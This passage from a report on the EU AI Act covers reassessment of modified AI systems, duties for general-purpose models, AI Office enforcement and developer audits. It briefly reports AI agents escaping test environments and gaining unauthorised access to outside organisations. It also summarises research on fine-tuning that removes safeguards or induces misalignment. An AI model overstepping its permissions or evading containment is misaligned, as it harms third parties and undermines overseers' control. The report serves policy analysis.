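A standard can still specify the method of measurement without setting a pass mark. JTC 21's programme includes drafts on evaluating computer vision and language processing. If two providers of hiring tools measure errors in the same way, employers and authorities can compare the tools.

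Standards can also set firm limits for the software around a model. Nannini and colleagues stress the need for controls outside the language model that restrict what an AI agent can access. A recruitment agent might be allowed to read CVs but not to email applicants. A tester could try 1,000 times to make it send an email, and every attempt should fail. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the draft cybersecurity standard is supposed to contain objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure achieves its aim. A logging standard could require a record of every email the agent sends, which an auditor could compare with the mail server's records.

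Such limits leave many risks unaddressed. For example, an agent that stays within its permissions can still rank applicants unfairly. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by The Future Society, a non-profit, which concluded that the planned standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

A standard for the performance of an open-ended system can probably only prescribe a process. The provider would describe the expected uses, identify possible harms, choose and justify measures and limits, and repeat the tests when something changed. This process handles new models better than a numerical limit fixed in advance would. But it again lets the provider decide what performance is acceptable, when the standard was supposed to narrow that freedom. It may even strengthen the provider's position, because an authority that thought the limits too lax would have to rebut the presumption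 of conformity.

The Commission could reduce this problem by setting numerical limits in common specifications for a few narrow uses, such as the largest acceptable gap between a hiring tool's results for men and women. These limits would also apply to hiring tools built on general-purpose models. People would dispute the limits, and some would turn out to be wrong, but governments would have voted on them and could change them. For a general chat assistant, a more modest rule would require the provider to publish the limits it has chosen and its reasons, so that outsiders could at least challenge them.

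## When a changed AI system must be assessed again

A conformity assessment covers an AI system as it was on the day of the assessment. The AI Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification, because providers would put off corrections if every change required one, and without any reassessment the technical documentation would soon describe a system that nobody uses. Article 3(23) defines substantial modification, and the 2026 amendment did not change that definition.

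### The definition and the exemption for learning systems

A substantial modification is a change made to a high-risk system after it has gone on sale or into use, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, or alter the intended purpose that the assessment covered. The law treats a substantially modified system as a new one.

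*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) traces the concept to the Commission's Blue Guide on product law. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the work or contributed to it. They are not responsible for its conclusions, but companies that constantly update their software would benefit from a narrow definition.

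Under the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as new only if the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Under the AI Act, the test is only whether compliance is "affected". Read literally, this could include an update that makes a hiring tool fairer. Authorities are unlikely to read it that strictly, and CERRE suggests asking whether the change brings new risks or significantly alters performance.

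Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes, but nobody plans each change that a learning system makes, so the exemption specifies what the provider can do instead. CERRE interprets it to mean that the changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment.

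Anyone considering a change can work through four questions:

1. Is the system already high-risk? If not, the change matters here only if it gives the system a high-risk purpose, in which case the system needs its first conformity assessment.
2. Did the provider plan the change in the initial assessment or, for a system that keeps learning, determine and document both the change and its effect on performance? If so, no new assessment is necessary.
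3. Does the change alter the intended purpose? If so, the system needs a new assessment.
4. Does the change affect compliance with any of the Act's requirements? If so, the system needs a new assessment. If not, the provider updates the documentation where necessary and carries on.

A customer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and must have it assessed. The Blue Guide allows whoever does the assessment to reuse earlier test results for anything the change has not affected.

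When a new assessment is required, the provider of a hiring tool repeats its self-assessment under Annex VI. A provider of biometric software may have to return to a notified body, so it has more reason to argue that a change was minor.

### Changing a hiring tool

In CERRE's main example, a retailer buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor has assessed it for entry-level shop jobs. CERRE then considers a series of changes and gives a fairly firm answer only for the first. The other answers in the table are based on the most likely reading of the definition.

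| Change | Who makes it | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Also judging employees for promotion, using staff records and video analysis | Retailer | Very likely |
| Ranking applicants for every job in the company | Retailer | Unclear |
| Retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Retailer | No, if the vendor planned it and set limits |
| Lowering the score needed for the shortlist | Retailer | No, if the vendor assessed that setting |
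| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model | Vendor | Probably, unless the first assessment covered the replacement's performance |

Extending the tool to promotions gives it a second use from the Act's list, and CERRE thinks moving from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. The retailer also feeds in attendance data and performance reviews, which the vendor never used in training or testing. Unless the vendor anticipated both changes, the retailer becomes a provider, perhaps without realising it.

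Under Article 25(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the vendor must then share technical documentation, explain known failures and give the retailer access for testing. The amendment also made a refusal punishable by a fine. However, CERRE finds no clear duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the change.

Using the tool to rank applicants for every job is harder to classify, because the listed use is still recruitment. But a test on shop assistants' applications shows little about how the tool ranks accountants. The retailer has gone beyond the stated purpose if the vendor described it as "entry-level retail roles", but not if the vendor wrote "recruitment". CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad purpose should require broader tests, but when the vendor assesses its own tool, no outsider checks beforehand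 that it ran them.

Routine retraining uses the same kind of data for the same purpose, but it may still make the tool less accurate for some groups of applicants. The retailer could check each retrained version against a plan that specifies the data, the schedule, the tests and the worst acceptable result for each group.

Lowering the shortlist threshold changes neither the code nor the training data. In an invented example, the tool wrongly rejects 14% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women, and lowering the threshold cuts these rates to 5% and 9%. The gap shrinks from six percentage points to four, but the ratio of the women's rate to the men's rises from 1.4 to 1.8. Whether the tool has become fairer depends on the measure, so the vendor must choose one before the retailer moves the slider. Because the vendor supplied the slider, it can hardly claim that it did not expect retailers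 to use it, but it may have tested only part of the range.

For tools built on rented models, the most common of these changes is replacing the general-purpose model. A vendor can easily foresee that its supplier will release a new version, but not how well that version will rank applicants. Requiring only that the vendor foresee the replacement would let one sentence in the documentation cover every future model. It makes more sense to require the vendor to set the tests and minimum results in advance, as the FDA does in its change plans for medical devices.

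A vendor might also test the new model on 5% of its customers' incoming applications. CERRE notes that this could count either as research or as putting a modified system into use. The Act's exemption for research before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, such tests have a separate procedure, which includes a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. It is unclear how this procedure applies when the old version is already on sale.

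### An update that degrades other systems

CERRE's hospital example involves four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, with more cautious doses for patients whom A classifies as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward and also uses A's classification to sound its alarm sooner for high-risk patients. System D uses C's estimates to help allocate beds.

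The vendor of System A recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Because the vendor described this update in advance, it is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C were built around the old risk classes. Suppose A used to classify 30 of every 100 elderly patients as high-risk and now classifies only 18 that way. For the other 12, B suggests less cautious doses and C's alarms go off later on the ward. A's new estimates of their surgical risk may well be correct, but C's vendor never tested the looser alarm settings on patients like them. If C then underestimates how many patients are deteriorating, D may free up intensive care beds that the hospital needs.

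None of this clearly triggers a new assessment. The change to A was planned, nobody has changed B, C or D, and nobody assessed the four systems as a whole. One solution would be to treat the combination as a single system and the hospital as its provider, but the hospital knows least about how the models work. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make written agreements with suppliers of AI used in those systems. That requirement may not help if the hospital connected the systems itself and the vendors have no dealings with one another.

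The example is hypothetical. A notified body might examine the update to A under medical device law, but it would not examine the alarms on the ward. A more practical safeguard would be for A's vendor to warn hospitals before the update and let them run the old and new versions side by side. A hospital could then see which patients the new version classifies differently and ask C's vendor whether the alarm settings still suit them.

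### Ten small losses

A series of permitted updates can also add up to a large change in one system. In an invented example, a hiring tool is 90% accurate when its provider assesses it. The provider allows each update to be at most one percentage point less accurate than the version before it.

| Version | Accuracy | Loss since previous version | Loss since assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assessed | 90% | – | – |
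| After update 1 | 89% | 1 point | 1 point |
| After update 2 | 88% | 1 point | 2 points |
| After update 5 | 85% | 1 point | 5 points |
| After update 10 | 80% | 1 point | 10 points |

All ten updates pass, yet the tool now misjudges 200 of every 1,000 applicants instead of 100. If the provider had compared each version with the one it originally assessed, still allowing a loss of one point, the second update would have failed. The provider should therefore require A₀ − Aₙ ≤ 1 rather than Aₙ₋₁ − Aₙ ≤ 1, where A₀ is the accuracy at assessment and Aₙ is the accuracy after update n.

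Comparing with the original also makes the loss easier to detect. In a test on 1,000 applications, chance alone can easily move the score by a point, so the provider might miss a single one-point loss but would almost certainly notice a loss of ten points.

The original test will become outdated, however, as jobs and applicants change. The provider should therefore also run the original and latest versions on recent applications. This may be impossible if the tool relies on a rented model that the developer has withdrawn, but the provider can at least keep a fixed minimum score. The provider also needs separate limits for different groups, because average accuracy can stay at 90% while accuracy for older applicants falls.

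Article 3(23) gives some support to this approach because it refers to the initial conformity assessment, not the previous version. But it also refers to "a change", so a provider could argue that none of its ten changes affected compliance by itself. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider requiring a periodic check on whether small updates have together become substantial, while weighing the extra burden on providers. Comparing each updated version with the original would catch the problem sooner and should add little work where the provider already tests each version.

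A provider could still get around it by reassessing its own tool after each drop in accuracy, making 89% the new baseline, then 88%. The provider would have to declare each time that the less accurate tool still met the Act's requirements, which would at least leave a record for the authorities.

### Can a provider foresee unpredictable drift?

Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on which candidates each manager liked and uses them to rank later applicants. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes systems that adapt after release, and they count accumulating memory as adaptation. So lawmakers presumably did not intend to require another conformity assessment for every new note.

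The agent's provider might argue that it foresaw the drift because its documentation says the agent will adapt to each manager. Nobody can list in advance what a learning system will learn, and if the law required such a list, the exemption in Article 43(4) would be useless. A critic could reply that a provider who knows only that behaviour will change has not determined anything in advance. The text supports this stricter view because the exemption covers changes to the system *and its performance*. Under the looser view, the least predictable systems would get the widest exemption.

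The provider could still set the permitted range of performance in advance, even though it could not predict what the agent would write in its notes or where in that range any copy would be. For example, it could require each customer's copy to agree with a panel of recruiters on at least 88% of 500 test applications, and cap the difference in errors between men and women. If a copy failed the weekly test, the software would delete its recent notes.

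This works only if the provider can detect drift. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, a new assessment would not help, because the agent's behaviour could move out of the assessed range the next day without anyone knowing.

Article 3(23) also applies only if the system itself changes. If a system becomes less accurate because applicants now use chatbots, that is not a substantial modification, and the provider has to deal with it through its duties after sale.

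### When is a modified system a new system?

Philosophers have long asked whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies this question to an AI system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model nightly for about a month. It also adds rules to reduce unfairness to older patients and changes how the system explains its results, while the hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is still the same system. Many doctors disagree and want it reassessed.

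According to Ferrario, an AI system remains the same as long as it has the same function, must meet the same requirements to work properly, and meets them to the same degree. By this test, the hospital probably has a new system, unless the provider had planned the changes. The fairness rules and new explanations changed the requirements, and the need for retraining suggests that performance had declined.

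This test makes the doctors' complaint more precise by showing that stable accuracy is not enough. But it is too strict to use as a legal rule. If a system must meet its requirements to exactly the same degree to remain the same system, even an update that only improves accuracy creates a new system. Ferrario also combines the requirements into a single overall level, so a gain in accuracy could hide a loss of fairness. The paper offers a way to think about audits but no tested procedure for them.

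For certification, it may be more useful to ask which old test results still apply. Few do after the language model is replaced, even if the product keeps its name and looks the same on screen.

Ferrario also finds no criterion in the AI Act for deciding whether two copies in use at the same time are the same system. The provider in the example has sold its system to twelve hospitals. If engineers at one hospital make a substantial modification to their copy, that copy needs a new assessment and the other eleven do not. If each copy stores information about its own users, an assessor who tests one learns less about the rest. Ferrario recommends that providers state the intended purpose in testable terms and report on trustworthiness in a standard form so that copies and versions can be compared.

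### Changing the prompt instead of the model

A vendor that wants its hiring tool to favour people with recent experience could retrain the model or add a sentence to the tool's standing instructions telling it to score candidates lower for career breaks. Either change could disadvantage women returning from parental leave. Retraining produces a new model file and probably some test results, but editing the instructions may produce neither.

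The choice should make no legal difference. Article 3(23) covers changes to the AI system, which includes much more than the model. CERRE's examples of changes that can affect compliance include new tools, new data sources, weaker filters and revised instructions that unlock new capabilities. A change to human oversight arrangements can also count.

A provider can avoid reassessment by treating edits to an AI system's instructions as routine settings changes and never testing their effect. Rules based on computing power don't cover such edits. For example, the threshold for deciding when a modified general-purpose model has a new provider is based on training compute, and rewriting a prompt involves no training. The best safeguard is probably to keep every version of the instructions and rerun the same tests after each edit, however the provider classifies it.

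A chat assistant poses a more basic problem, because nobody has assessed it as a high-risk system, so there is no assessed version to compare it with. A company that uses the assistant to build a tool for filtering CVs has given it a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company may get little help from the assistant's original provider, which has no duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. CERRE notes that the separate rule on written agreements with suppliers has no such exception, so the original provider may still have to help under that rule.

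The result is less clear if the company gives the assistant to all its employees. Staff in the personnel department might use it to summarise CVs and later to compare candidates' skills, but still rank the candidates themselves. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers of high-risk systems. That concern is fair, but a high threshold would let a company automate most of its recruitment in small steps that nobody approved as a whole.

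The question is even harder for AI agents. An assistant asked to "fill the vacancy by Friday" might decide to rank the applicants, although neither its provider nor the employer had given it that purpose. CERRE thinks the current rule fits such cases badly because it assumes that somebody has decided to use the system in a high-risk area.

### The incentive to leave older systems unchanged

Article 111(2) applies a different test to systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply. They are exempt unless their design has changed significantly since then. The article does not use the term "substantial modification", and the full definition would hardly fit, because an older system never had an initial conformity assessment under the Act in which its provider could have planned changes.

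Suppose a vendor discovers that its older hiring tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified women and that a redesigned ranking method would cut this to 15%. If the redesign counts as significant, the vendor must make the whole tool comply with the Act. If the vendor leaves the tool unchanged, the Act's high-risk rules still don't apply to it. Customers and discrimination law may push the vendor to correct the tool anyway, but the exemption gives it a reason not to. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to sell the first copy of a tool just before 2 December 2027 instead of just after.

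The European Parliament and Council did not fully settle how much a provider may change a system. The amendment's preamble refers to an unchanged design in one sentence and a significant change in another. The article itself sets the threshold at a significant change, so small bug fixes are probably safe. A new language model would be hard to call insignificant if it changed how the tool ranked most applicants. The article also refers only to design, so it is unclear what happens when a customer uses an unaltered older tool for a new purpose.

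The exemption has an end date only for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has changed them. A hiring tool sold only to private companies could stay exempt indefinitely if it never changed significantly, though few tools built on rented models are likely to meet that condition. The exemption will therefore most benefit providers of older, self-contained software, including software that badly needs improvement.

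### The missing guidelines

The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. In December 2025 the Commission promised them for 2026 in its statement *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that they were on a long list of planned guidance, which also included incident reporting and responsibilities along the supply chain.

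The Commission started with guidelines on which systems are high-risk, publishing a draft in May 2026, more than three months after the original deadline. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft deals only with classification and that guidance on compliance will follow. The Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE published its paper in June, and by early December it did not appear to have issued even a draft. The 2026 amendment set deadlines for several other guidelines, but not for these.

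CERRE wants the guidelines to include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, written for engineers as well as lawyers. The Commission could borrow from existing guidance on software in medical devices, which includes a flowchart. It could also borrow from its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, which defines substantial modification in a very similar way. One test in the draft is whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible. This test suits security patches, but it would not help a vendor decide how much less accurate a hiring tool may become for older applicants before it must be assessed again.

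CERRE also argues that routine updates should normally remain exempt, so that providers are not afraid to improve their products. This is reasonable if "routine" means that the provider has tested the update against limits it set beforehand. If it only means "frequent", the exemption would cover all ten updates in the accuracy example.

The timing of the guidelines matters because a provider has to describe its planned changes in the initial assessment. Providers of hiring tools that launch when the rules begin to apply in December 2027 will write those descriptions during 2027. If the guidelines are published later, some providers will find that their descriptions were too vague and that an update they thought was covered requires a new assessment.

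## General-purpose models: rules for the developer instead of a product certificate

The AI Act gives the developer of a general-purpose AI model duties that continue from one version to the next. Nobody has to certify the model, so there is no assessed version to compare a changed one with.

### Why a model gets no CE mark

A CE mark belongs on a product with an intended purpose, but the language model inside a hiring tool can also debug software and answer medical questions. The Act's preamble treats the model as a component that becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent built on another company's model therefore comes under two sets of rules, one for the model's developer and one for the company that supplies the agent. If one company develops the model and supplies the agent, it must follow both sets.

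A CE mark on a model could also mislead buyers. An employer might take it as evidence that a hiring tool built on the model treats applicants fairly, although fairness also depends on the tool's instructions, data and settings. But without a certificate for the model, the provider of the hiring tool has to vouch for a component it usually cannot inspect.

### Articles 51 to 56

| Article | Content |
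|---|---|
| 51 | Defines which models pose a systemic risk |
| 52 | Developers of such models must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that their model is an exception |
| 53 | All developers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| 54 | Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU |
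| 55 | For models with systemic risk, developers must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack |
| 56 | Provides for codes of practice |

Systemic risk is the danger that the most capable models will cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, and that harm can spread through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must rebut this presumption to avoid the extra duties, whereas in product law a presumption helps a maker that follows a standard.

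A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold of 10²⁵. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

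The threshold is easy to apply, and a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it. But it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do, and better training methods let smaller models catch up with older, larger ones. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold. Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

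### The safety chapter of the code of practice

Article 55 does not specify which tests a developer must run or when to repeat them. Independent experts supplied much of this detail in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs this chapter first writes a framework describing how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept. For each model, it must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. It then tests the model, decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable under its own framework, and sends the AI Office a model report explaining its decision. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market.

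The developer must update the report when there is reason to think its justification for releasing the model no longer holds. Further training, new tools, more computing power per answer or a serious incident can provide such a reason. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the changed version. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

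This suits changing AI better than the rules on substantial modification, which apply only when the system itself changes. Under the code, a developer may have to reconsider an unchanged model if outsiders find a new way around its safeguards.

The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model before release, unless the model is at least about as safe as an earlier one that has generally been through the full assessment, or unless the developer has searched for qualified evaluators without success. The developer chooses the evaluators and, like the provider of a hiring tool, decides what level of risk is acceptable.

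Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Developers that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show how by other means.

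The European Union's 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act. The Commission now only publishes its view of whether the code is adequate.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, require the developer to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use these powers if talks are not enough. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

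The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

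Two incidents during the summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents had occurred, what effects they had in the EU and what the companies had changed since.

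The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In September, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be drastic because every product built on the model would need a replacement model. The recall would also be incomplete if people had already downloaded the model.

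It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such incidents, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the incidents. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the developers did not intend to run any. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. This seems the better reading for models already subject to that article, because the duty would otherwise have little effect before release. CERRE notes that the procedure for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

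### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Many companies fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. Nannini and colleagues cite the Commission's 2025 guidelines, under which a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only its modification. If the company does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is one third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

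For the model with 200 billion parameters, the limit is one third of 3 × 10²⁵, or 10²⁵ operations:

| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ | – |
| Modification at the limit | 8.3 trillion | 10²⁵ | 100% |
| Specialising in recruitment documents | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.12% |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each | 3 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00004% |

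Even the smallest of these modifications can change a model's behaviour drastically. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) had already shown that ten harmful examples were enough to undo many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, for less than 20 cents. So little fine-tuning can alter behaviour because the model already has the relevant abilities, and a few examples can change when it uses them.

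Nannini and colleagues mention criticism that the one-third limit covers both too much and too little. It could cover a company that uses a lot of computing power to teach a model Estonian without making it any more dangerous, and miss one that removes the model's safeguards using very little. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could choose a different test.

The limit matters less for a hiring tool, because the company supplying it is already responsible for the whole high-risk system. The gap is in uses that are not high-risk. A company that removes a model's safeguards against cyberattacks and offers the result as a general assistant may have neither a model developer's duties nor those of a high-risk provider. The original developer can screen fine-tuning on its own servers, but not on downloaded copies. Under a fairer rule, the modifier would rerun the original developer's safety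 tests and be treated as the provider if the results were substantially worse. This would cost more than counting operations, and the developer would have to share its tests.

### Turning a general assistant into a hiring tool

When a recruitment agency uses a licensed chat assistant to build a tool for filtering CVs, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25, the assistant's original provider is no longer responsible for that system. The agency must assess the tool's accuracy, risks and data, although it knows little about how the underlying model works.

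The model's developer must give the agency basic documentation under Article 53. The assistant's provider must offer the fuller help described in Article 25(2), unless it has ruled out high-risk use. The agency can also rely on the written agreements with suppliers that Article 25(4) requires.

The 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies that the written agreement must cover. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is free. An agency that downloads an open model therefore seems to need an agreement with the model's developer, who may never have heard of the agency and has little reason to reply.

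Providers may find it hard to rule out high-risk use. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if advertisements or examples promote them. An assistant whose provider shows customers how to shortlist applicants would therefore be high-risk from the start, and the agency would normally be its deployer rather than a new provider.

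This would move the duties to the company that knows more about the assistant and can correct it for all customers at once. However, a provider that accepted every listed use would have to assess the assistant for exam marking, credit scoring and many other tasks. Most providers would probably exclude these uses from all their documents instead. Employers could still ask the assistant to rank applicants, and the agency would lose its right to help under Article 25(2). To enforce the exclusion, a provider could train the assistant to refuse to rank CVs, but this might also stop it from helping a job seeker choose between two drafts. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

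### Agents that enter a high-risk use on their own

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to clear an office inbox. The agent finds 40 job applications, decides that 25 are unsuitable and sends rejections. Neither the employer nor the supplier chose this use, so Article 25 does not clearly make either of them the provider of a high-risk system.

If the manager had asked the agent to fill a vacancy, it would be reasonable to hold the employer responsible, because the task was recruitment even if nobody mentioned ranking. In the inbox case, the supplier is in a better position to prevent the problem, because it knows what the agent can do and can block rejections or require a person to approve them. But making the supplier liable for every unexpected act would give the employer little reason to choose the agent's permissions carefully.

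Nannini and colleagues describe two options for companies that supply agents for general use. A supplier can exclude areas such as employment, credit and healthcare through both contracts and technical restrictions, or it can design the agent to meet the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply. Similarly, under the draft guidelines, an agent sold for "any office task" would probably be high-risk unless its supplier properly excluded recruitment.

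Neither option fully covers an agent that works around a restriction its supplier thought was effective. The rules for models may help, because they require a developer to consider loss of control before release. But these rules concern large-scale harm, not 25 wrongly rejected applicants. In early 2026 the AI Office still described its thinking on agents as preliminary.

### Who audits the developers

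Rules for developers depend on somebody checking what the developers report. Several arrangements now exist or will soon begin:

| Audit | What it examines | Who selects the auditor | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review, October 2026 | Anthropic's claims about misalignment risk | Voluntary arrangement with Anthropic | Nothing |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Presumably whether the developer follows the law and its own safety framework | Presumably the developer | The state can require an audit every year |
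| White House accord, auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Presumably internal safety controls | The developer | Nothing; the accord is voluntary |
| Outside evaluation under the EU code | The systemic risks of a particular model | The developer | Nothing directly, but the AI Office sees the result |
| Evaluation by the AI Office | Compliance with the AI Act, or systemic risks | The Commission | Information and access to the model, with fines for refusal |

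In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It considered the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Unpublished examples also suggested to METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from public information.

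Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The federal arrangement is looser. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed an accord with the US president in September, agreeing to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

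Audits of developers can be much more efficient than product certificates. Suppose 3,000 companies build high-risk tools on the same model, which changes six times a year. Assessing every tool after each change would take 18,000 assessments a year, each repeating some of the same work on the model. An auditor at the developer could examine the model once per version and see training records that none of the 3,000 companies has. The auditor could also examine how the developer tests models before release and uses them internally. A CE mark on a product would not have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026, because they happened during testing.

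METR's review also shows that an outside reviewer can criticise a developer's evidence while agreeing with its conclusion. A certificate usually records only that a product passed. Readers can use METR's reasons to judge when to reconsider the conclusion, because a conclusion based on a model's limited abilities becomes weaker with each more capable model. An annual audit could therefore be out of date within months unless a major new version triggered another audit.

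Audits of developers can have the same weaknesses as paid certification, since most of these arrangements let the developer choose its auditor. The small number of developers could increase the pressure on auditors to please them. A notified body that loses one manufacturer may have hundreds of others, but an auditor whose only clients are the six companies in the accord would lose a sixth of its clients by offending one. Charging no fee, as METR did in earlier evaluations, helps, but a reviewer still needs the developer's permission to see unpublished material next time.

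An auditor may also have few standards to judge the developer by. If it checks only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a lax framework will pass. Even a strict audit of catastrophic risks would not show whether a hiring tool built on the model treats women fairly, so somebody must still test the finished tool.

An open letter from three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. Article 92 already allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, though mainly where the information it has requested is insufficient or where it is investigating systemic risks. The developer would not choose these experts and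 would have to give them access. The amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but the office's evaluation unit has 36 people and could hardly examine every major version of every model this way.

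## Post-market duties: finding failures after release

Product certificates and developer audits record what someone found by a particular date. Failures that appear later are found only if someone looks for them, and the AI Act divides that work among the provider, the deployer and the authorities.

### What 3,000 clean tests leave open

Suppose a provider tests its hiring tool on 3,000 applications and finds no serious error. If the tool's true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate we cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

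p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 tests, p is about 0.001. If employers use the tool a million times a day, it could make up to 1,000 serious errors daily despite passing every test. The provider would need about three million clean tests to rule out more than one such error a day.

Even this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If all 3,000 applications come from one retailer, they provide less evidence than the same number from many retailers would.

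At that error rate, the tool makes 1,000 errors on its first day in use, but people may not recognise them as a pattern. If 20,000 employers share the million daily uses equally, each sees about one error every 20 days and may well dismiss it as a fluke, so somebody has to collect the evidence from all of them.

### What providers and deployers must do

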